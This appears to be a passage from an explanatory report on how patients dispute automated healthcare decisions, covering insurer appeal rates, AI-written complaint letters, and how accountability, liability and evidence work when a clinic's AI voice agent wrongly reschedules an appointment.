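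In its 2026 report on skilled nursing, HHS OIG recommends that Medicare's administrators regularly collect data on each request, including the service and any contractor involved. That would show where reversal rates are unusual. Somebody would still have to read a sample of the unappealed denials to estimate how many were wrong.

### Why patients don't dispute

Patients can't dispute a change they don't know about, such as an overbooked slot or a silent removal from a waiting list. Insurers usually tell patients about a denial, but many patients don't know what they can do next. In KFF's 2023 survey, 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51% were unsure, and 9% thought they had no such right. Awareness was lowest among people with marketplace plans, at 34%, compared with 45% in Medicaid (the programme for people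 on low incomes) and 58% in Medicare.

Not knowing about appeals can't be the only reason so few people file them. More than half of the Medicare respondents knew about outside appeals, but 88.5% of Medicare Advantage denials were never appealed even to the insurer, which is the easier step. KFF also found that only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year filed a formal appeal.

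Some people are probably too ill to appeal a denial. HHS OIG found that insurers refused 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from nursing home residents, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. Many residents would struggle to prepare an appeal without help from a relative or the home. Other people don't appeal because they expect to lose. A patient has reason to appeal only if the chance of winning, multiplied by what winning is worth, exceeds the trouble of appealing. Someone who believes that one appeal in ten succeeds may therefore accept a denial that they would fight if they knew the rate was eight in ten. An insurer could correct that belief by printing its reversal rate for the service on the denial letter.

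Nobody appealed 99.7% of HealthCare.gov denials, but we can't infer from this that all those patients were harmed or that they were satisfied. Some may have owed nothing because the claim was a duplicate, or decided that a small bill wasn't worth an afternoon of paperwork. Similarly, callers who hang up raise a clinic's containment rate, but they aren't necessarily satisfied.

Having help also affects how often decisions are challenged. HHS OIG's figure of 18% includes appeals by providers as well as patients, and a nursing facility that wants to admit and bill a patient has its own reason to appeal. The share of denials appealed also ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, to 19.9% at CVS Health. A patient whose appointment has been moved has no such help, because the clinic that could provide it is the one that made the mistake, but phoning a clinic is less work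 than writing an appeal if someone answers.

### Complaints that patients write with AI

Chatbots remove some of this effort because they can turn a patient's notes into a formal letter within seconds, but staff need much longer to answer it. In 2026, the Medical Protection Society (MPS), which advises doctors on legal issues and indemnity, polled almost 160 GP practice managers in the UK. Only 7% had not come across an AI-generated complaint, according to LBC's *GPs receiving 20-page complaints from patients 'generated by AI'*, and 45% said such complaints were increasing workloads and harming wellbeing and morale.

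Dr Sarah Townley of MPS said that complaint letters written with chatbots can run to 20 pages or more, make questionable legal arguments and still contain the chatbot's coaching. One practice replied to such a letter with MPS's help and within minutes received a response that raised new issues. She also thinks the tools encourage people to complain in the heat of the moment instead of trying a simpler route.

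A long complaint can keep a patient's concerns from being investigated. *Case Study*, from the private healthcare complaints service ISCAS, describes a patient whose AI-assisted complaint contained so many points that the two sides never agreed what it was about. The process stopped, and nobody could investigate the original concerns.

Townley also gave the main argument for these tools, which is that they help people who lack confidence, face a language barrier or have a condition that makes writing difficult. These are often the same people who can't get past an AI receptionist. If a stroke has left a patient with speech that a voice agent can't follow, a letter written with a chatbot's help may be their best way to object.

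The poll probably makes AI letters look worse than they are. Managers notice an AI letter that is 20 pages long or still has the chatbot's advice in it, but they have no reason to suspect a clear half-page that a patient wrote with the same tool. The AI letters they recognize are therefore a biased sample, just as appealed denials are. The 7% is also the share of practices that have seen at least one such complaint, not the share of complaints that are like this. The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, measured the share of complaints in its own field and found signs of AI in 51% of sampled files, according to Shakespeare Martineau's *AI-Generated Complaints* (2026). The law firm warns that tools for detecting AI text are unreliable and may be unfair to disabled and multilingual people.

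If AI makes disputing easier, a clinic's reversal rate will probably fall even as more patients get help. Suppose patients at the invented clinic now dispute 40 of the 200 wrong changes and 120 correct ones, and staff still reverse 80% of the disputed changes that were wrong. The clinic now corrects 32 of the 200 errors (16%) instead of 8, but its reversal rate drops from 40% to 20%, and a manager may conclude that patients have become unreasonable. Checking the recordings for all 160 disputes takes eight hours, at three minutes each. If each dispute arrives as a 20-page letter that takes an hour to read and answer, staff need another 160 hours. Most of the extra work comes from the length of the letters, which a clinic can reduce.

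Mid Cheshire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust warns patients that AI can make a complaint too complicated, and that the trust may ask them to submit it again. Sending a complaint back is a poor response to someone who used a chatbot because they struggle to write, and the delay could mean that a patient loses the slot they are trying to recover. Ringing the patient to ask what happened is usually quicker for both sides.

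Guidance can keep complaint letters short without banning chatbots. Pye (2026), in *'Please complain in your own words' rather than relying on AI*, reports that local GP committees accept that a chatbot can help patients organise their thoughts but warn that it may add untrue details or laws that don't apply. LMC's *Complaints and the use of artificial intelligence (AI) template text* asks patients to explain what happened, when, how it affected them and what they want the practice to do. The hypothetical patient could cover all four in a text message: "I rang this morning to check the time of my visit on 3 March. Your system moved it to 14 April, and nobody has looked at my wound. Please give me a visit that week."

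## Who is accountable when an automated change causes harm

In the text message, the hypothetical patient asks for an earlier visit without saying who was at fault for the mistake. The clinic can book that visit before anyone decides who was. But suppose nobody at the clinic reads the message until mid-March, and by then the patient needs a second operation because the wound is infected. The patient will now want to know who is accountable, which can mean several things.

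### Four meanings of "accountable"

A party can owe the patient an *explanation* of what happened. It can have a *duty to repair*, which means restoring what the patient lost through the error, as far as possible. It can be *liable*, which means a court could make it pay. And it can deserve *blame* for a wrong it could have avoided.

A clinic may owe a patient an explanation and a new visit even if no reasonable precaution would have prevented the error. A careless receptionist may deserve blame even though the employer pays. If the patient had been seen on 4 March and healed normally, the clinic would still have owed the explanation and the visit, but the patient would have had little to sue for.

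In the hypothetical case, the four kinds of accountability fall roughly as follows:

| | Explanation | Repair | Liability | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Owes it to the patient | Must find a visit, correct the note and tell anyone who received it | The most likely defendant | Yes, if it let the agent delay post-operative visits without limit or left messages unread |
| Voice-agent vendor | Owes it to the clinic, which can't explain the error alone | Must fix the agent and look for similar calls | To the clinic under their contract, and possibly to the patient | Yes, if it knew the agent mistook questions for requests |
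| Record-system vendor | Must supply the log | Only if its software blocks the correction | Unlikely | Little, because the database stored what the agent sent |
| Receptionist | Can say what he or she saw and did | Must pass the complaint to somebody who can act | Very unlikely in person | None for a change he or she never saw |

The record-system vendor would bear more responsibility if its booking screen had hidden the earlier date from staff, or if its log had attributed the agent's change to the receptionist.

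### When the facts change

Suppose the patient misspoke and said "change my appointment" instead of "check my appointment". The agent then did what the patient asked, so the clinic is much less to blame. It may still bear some blame, because a human scheduler would probably have asked why the patient wanted to put off a wound check for six weeks, and the clinic could have made the agent ask. The clinic should still offer an early visit once the patient calls back, because the wound needs examining whoever made the mistake.

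If a receptionist approved the move, blame depends on what the screen showed and how much time the receptionist had. A receptionist who read the patient's question and approved 14 April anyway was careless. One who saw only "patient requests 14 April", in a list of 200 changes, had almost no chance of catching the error, and automation bias would have made that even less likely. In both cases the clinic is responsible for correcting the error, and an employer is normally liable for its staff's negligence at work.

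If the vendor had replaced the model overnight, the clinic might be unable to explain why an agent that worked on Thursday failed on Friday. Suppose the vendor serves 300 clinics that each make 200 changes a day, and the new model gets 1% of them wrong. Each clinic has two errors that day, which looks like bad luck, but the vendor has 600 across all its clinics. Only the vendor can see the pattern, so it should have to explain the error to this clinic and warn the others. The clinic deserves blame only if the vendor gave notice of the update and nobody tested it.

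### Why the clinic should answer first

The case for holding the deployer accountable first rests on five premises:

1. The clinic chose to put the agent on its phone line.
2. The clinic decided, or accepted, what the agent could change without approval.
3. The patient rang the clinic and may not know that the vendor exists.
4. Only the clinic can open a slot or amend its own record.
5. Help comes too late if the patient must first work out which company failed.

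The third, fourth and fifth premises are enough to show that the clinic should give the explanation and make the repair, even if the error was the vendor's. The first two support blaming the clinic, but only for risks it could have known about. None of the five means the clinic should bear the whole cost in the end.

Current practice in the United States is close to this. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, Tanner (2026) reports that Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, an industry body, said the healthcare provider is the liable party in most states when something goes wrong with an AI tool. Anderson also described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control agents and take responsibility for them.

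The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, wants to hold accountable whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA's November brief gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. The AMA has an interest in moving liability away from its members, but its principle is a sensible way to divide the final cost. It is a poor rule for deciding whom the patient should ring, because finding out who was best placed to prevent an error can take months.

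Clinics can object that they have no way to inspect the model. They can test it from outside, though, and they can limit its authority without understanding it. A rule that sends every delay to a post-operative visit to staff would have stopped this error whatever the model did. Testing is weaker against rare errors. If the agent misreads one question about dates in 500, a clinic that makes 50 test calls has this chance of seeing the error at least once:

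1 − (499/500)⁵⁰ ≈ 10%

A vendor that handles 100,000 such calls would expect 200 of these errors. The objection is therefore a good reason to make the vendor share its error data and pay for failures the clinic could not have found, but not to make the patient wait.

Small practices also have little power to negotiate. A surgery with three doctors will probably get the vendor's standard contract, and one that is losing receptionists may feel it has to sign. A practice can still refuse to switch on automatic rescheduling, and it can get help from larger bodies. *AI in practice*, from the regional health board North Central London ICB, directs practices to the board's own clinical safety officers for the risk assessment they have to complete. But safety officers can't change the vendor's terms. That would take joint purchasing, or a law setting minimum duties that vendors can't contract out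 of.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails in a clinic, the blame can fall on a nearby person who had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a *moral crumple zone* protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the human operator.

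Elish discusses the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Other valves, which should have let water in, had been left closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator tank, so they inferred it from another tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed "human error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but the managers had ignored problems with the filters and the designers had created a misleading control room.

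The false diabetes record described earlier fits this pattern, because the NHS representative blamed the member of staff who saved the wrong draft. In *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, the commentator rationals points out that the safeguard failed "under ordinary working conditions".

Sometimes the person closest to the error is at fault, and calling every operator a crumple zone would excuse a receptionist who deletes complaints unread. To judge fault, the clinic can ask whether most competent receptionists would have caught the error with the same screen and queue. If not, it should review the screen and queue before it disciplines anyone.

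The public may also blame the hospital. Experiments summarised by Cambridge Judge Business School found that people held a hospital more responsible for harm, and were more likely to take legal action, when AI was involved than when a doctor acted alone. They held it less responsible when the doctor had combined the AI's advice with an independent assessment. The experiments used clinical scenarios, so the results may not apply to bookings. They still give hospitals a reason to advertise human involvement, and if the human's role is nominal, advertising it helps to create the crumple zone.

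### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described the opposite problem, in which nobody seems to deserve the blame. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that nobody can fully predict or control a machine that learns, so blaming its maker or operator for its behaviour would be unfair, and blaming the machine makes no sense. He called the result a *responsibility gap*.

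In the hypothetical case, nobody at the clinic or the vendor intended the move or could have predicted that this question, in this caller's voice, would trigger it. But voice agents are well known to mishear words and misread requests, so a clinic that lets one delay wound checks can foresee that it will eventually delay one that shouldn't wait. The clinic or the vendor can be blamed if it took that risk carelessly, even though it couldn't have foreseen the details.

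Nobody may be to blame if the vendor tested the agent thoroughly, the clinic limited its authority, and staff checked samples of its changes, but an error still got through. Even then, the clinic owes the patient an explanation and a visit, so blame is the only one of the four kinds of accountability that is missing. Once somebody reports the error, the clinic and the vendor can't call the same mistake unforeseeable again, so they can be blamed if it recurs.

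### What courts have made of chatbots

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot told Moffatt to buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

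Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

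The decision binds no other court, and the law professor Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "low-level" and its analysis rather superficial. Later rulings by higher courts in Germany reach similar conclusions. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot had falsely told users that the clinic's two managing directors held specialist titles. The clinic also used the chatbot to schedule appointments, according to Eckert (2026) in *Liability for AI*. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own conduct. ZWP online, a dental news site, reports that the court refused to regard the chatbot as a "third party" from which the clinic could distance itself.

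The Hamm ruling is a limited guide for patients. A consumer association brought the case under competition law and won an order to stop the false claims, plus €260, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW. No patient sought compensation. The ruling was also not final in June 2026, when an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice was open (CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026)).

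On 9 June 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for AI summaries that falsely tied two publishers to scams. Google had argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources (Heaton, *You can't blame the AI*, 2026). Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) says an English court would probably take an approach similar to *Moffatt*, although it is unsettled how much supervision counts as reasonable and how responsibility is divided when a supplier runs the chatbot.

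All these cases are about false statements, but the hypothetical agent's main error was changing the appointment. The message "Your visit is on 14 April" was true by the time the patient read it. *Moffatt* would fit better if the agent had confirmed a booking that did not exist and the patient had relied on it. For a real but unwanted change, the rulings help only by showing that courts are unlikely to let a clinic treat its agent as a separate party.

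### American law on electronic agents

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws that almost every U.S. state has adopted. It defines an *electronic agent* as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to records without human review. In their comments, the commissioners describe such an agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results, and is bound whether or not anyone reviewed the particular transaction. They also foresaw programs that learn and rewrite their own instructions, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

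Section 10 protects individuals who make a mistake while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. If the hypothetical patient had said "change" instead of "check", the patient could cancel the effect of the request on four conditions:

- The agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
- The patient promptly told the clinic about the error and that he or she did not intend the change.
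- The patient took reasonable steps to return anything received.
- The patient had gained no benefit from the change.

A patient who calls back 35 minutes later should meet the last three conditions. Whether the first is met depends on the clinic. If the agent had read out both dates and waited for the patient to confirm, the patient could no longer rely on section 10, so clinics have a legal incentive to add a read-back. A clinic can't remove the protection in its terms of service.

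Section 10 doesn't extend this right to the agent's own errors. The commissioners call these system errors and mostly leave them to the ordinary law of mistake. So a patient who used the wrong word has a clearer right than one whose words the software misinterpreted. The difference may matter little in practice, because a clinic would struggle to show that a patient who only asked a question had agreed to anything.

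The law may not cover a phone call about a medical visit. It applies to business, commercial and governmental dealings between people who have agreed to deal electronically, and the commissioners' examples are mostly orders for goods. Even where it applies, it can't take the 3 March slot away from the patient who booked it.

Another doctrine, *apparent authority*, binds an organisation when its own conduct leads a customer to reasonably believe that an agent can act for it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this to chatbots that carry a company's branding and an official role. If the agent had promised to keep 3 March free, the patient could make the same argument. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that even if a clinic argues that the agent had no authority to promise anything, it may still have to investigate the error and check whether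 it affected other people.

### When a delay becomes negligence

To win damages for the infected wound, the patient would normally have to prove that the clinic owed a duty of care, that it fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused the injury. In England, the duty extends to what receptionists do. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a man with a head injury left an emergency department after a receptionist told him he would wait four to five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within about half an hour. He suffered permanent brain damage, and the UK Supreme Court held the hospital trust responsible for the misleading information, without distinguishing between medical and clerical staff. The trust's position would probably have been no better if software had given him the same answer.

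The patient could argue that a reasonable clinic would not let software postpone a wound check by six weeks without anyone's approval, or leave a message about the change unread. Causation may be harder to prove. An English court would ask whether an examination on 3 March would more likely than not have prevented the second operation. If the chance was only 40%, the claim would normally fail, even though the patient lost that chance because of the delay.

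NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, confirmed in September 2026 guidance that its schemes cover clinical services that involve AI, including administrative AI tools such as chatbots and triage. It adds that a manufacturer may be liable under product liability law if its system malfunctions. GPCE (2025), the committee that represents English GPs, warns that general practices may remain liable where they have a *non-delegable* duty of care, meaning one they still owe after handing the task to somebody else. It calls the area largely uncharted.

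The Medical Protection Society wants the government to classify AI systems as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, according to Arab48's *بريطانيا* (2026). Patients could then sue a developer over a defect without proving that the developer was careless. They would still have to show a defect, and an agent that misreads one call in 500 might not count as defective if that is no worse than people reasonably expect.

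### Contracts that shift the cost

A contract between the practice and the vendor can determine who finally pays. An *indemnity* makes one side reimburse the other's losses, and a *cap* limits how much. Suppose a practice pays £12,000 a year for its agent, the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, and a patient wins £150,000 for an error that was wholly the vendor's. The practice or its insurer must cover the remaining £138,000. The vendor then has little financial reason to prevent rare but serious errors, which a practice is least able to find by testing.

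The patient hasn't signed this contract, so the cap doesn't limit what the patient can claim from either company. A clinic in England also can't protect itself with a recorded warning that its AI makes mistakes, because a business can't use a notice to exclude liability for injury caused by its own negligence.

GPCE advises practices to set out the supplier's responsibilities and liability clearly. For an agent that changes bookings, the contract should at least require notice before a model update, access to recordings and logs, and help in tracing other affected patients. Before signing, a practice also has to check that the product meets NHS standards. In guidance on AI scribes, Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026) holds the organisation or person using a non-compliant product liable for its use.

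Insurance can cover some of the losses that the contract does not. In May 2025, Lloyd's of London began offering policies, through the start-up Armilla, that cover claims by people harmed by faulty AI products (PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026)). Tanner reports that Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained its own malpractice insurance. Anderson takes this as a sign that technology companies may begin to accept shared liability.

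### Whether England's safety standards cover AI phone systems

Two English standards aim to prevent harm from health IT systems. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the system. According to *GP mythbuster 109*, guidance from the care regulator CQC, the manufacturer and the organisation must each carry out their own risk assessment. The manufacturer must also appoint a clinical safety officer, and a practice must keep a *hazard log*, a list of what could go wrong and what the practice has done about it. An entry for the hypothetical agent might be "Treats a question as a request to reschedule; may delay urgent follow-up; staff approve any delay to a post-operative visit".

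Neither standard has a category for telephone systems. NHS Digital's *Step by step guidance* has three tests: whether the product is for publicly funded care in England, whether it supports health or social care, and whether it influences, supports or manages patients' care in "real-time or near-real-time". Software that only reads out opening hours might fail the last test, but an agent that reschedules a wound check or records a caller's symptoms should pass it. The standards are strongly recommended but not required for wholly private clinics.

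NHS England tells practices that it is "imperative" to make sure an AI receptionist meets DCB0129, and that the decision to sign the contract is ultimately theirs. It does not mention DCB0160, as a reader pointed out under Pulse's *GPs told to ensure they are not breaching contract*. A practice that checked only the vendor's paperwork would miss the hazards that its own settings create, such as letting the agent book without approval.

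The standards have little force so far because health bodies only have to "have regard to" the current versions, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Parliament has since allowed future versions to require compliance and, from February 2026, to bind IT suppliers directly. Binding suppliers could give small practices some of the protection they can't negotiate for themselves. The review's eleven focus groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory, but they found gaps on AI and on monitoring after launch, and considered the current compliance checks insufficient.

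### The evidence a patient needs

A patient with a claim needs to show what was said, what the software did and what the delay caused. Different organisations are likely to hold each part:

| Evidence | What it could show | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Call recording | The patient only asked about the time | Voice-agent vendor, on the clinic's behalf |
| Transcript and the agent's instruction to the calendar | Whether the error lay in the hearing or the interpretation | Voice-agent vendor |
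| Model version and settings that morning | Whether an update or the clinic's own choice played a part | Vendor and clinic |
| Appointment history and audit trail | When the visit moved and which staff saw it | Clinic |
| Text about 14 April and the phone's call log | When the patient learned of the move and objected | Patient |
| Notes on the wound | Whether an earlier visit would have helped | Clinic and hospital |

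The practice may have less information about its calls than it expects. NHS England warns that a practice can lose sight of its overall call volumes once a virtual receptionist answers the phone. If the practice changes vendor, it may also lose access to old recordings unless the contract provides for it.

Retention periods for evidence vary. The NHS *Records Management Code of Practice* sets a three-year period for recorded calls that may be needed in a negligence claim, which matches the usual time limit for bringing one. A practice that treats its recordings as quality checks may delete them much sooner. In the United States, HIPAA sets no retention period for call recordings. The patient should therefore write to the clinic on the day of the dispute, ask it to preserve the recording and the vendor's logs, and keep a screenshot of the text. In Britain and the EU, the patient can also request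 a copy of the recording as personal data.

Missing evidence can count against the organisation that should have had it. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada relied on its contract terms without producing them and offered no evidence of the correct fare. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The tribunal rejected the contract defence and accepted Moffatt's figure for the fare, assuming that any better evidence would have hurt Air Canada's case. A clinic that deletes a recording after the patient disputes the change risks a similar inference.

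### Where to report an administrative error

Most wrong bookings will never reach a court, so other clinics can learn about them only if somebody reports them. In England, NHS staff can use the Learn from Patient Safety Events service, which takes reports from general practices as well as hospitals. It covers events that could have harmed a patient, so a delayed wound check qualifies even if the wound healed. The Yellow Card scheme, run by the medicines and devices regulator, also accepts reports from patients. It covers medical devices, but software that only books appointments will not normally count as a medical device.

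Public collections of AI incidents are broader but include few errors of this kind. The OECD's monitor draws on news reports, which rarely cover something like a moved appointment. It logged the Aesthetify case as *German Court Holds Doctors Liable for AI Chatbot's False Medical Claims* (2026). The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, lets anyone submit a case, although its editors also look for public sources.

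Whichever scheme a clinic uses, its report should name the vendor, the model version and the kind of misreading, such as "question treated as request to reschedule". If staff file the event only as "appointment error", nobody searching the reports can connect it with the same mistake at another clinic.
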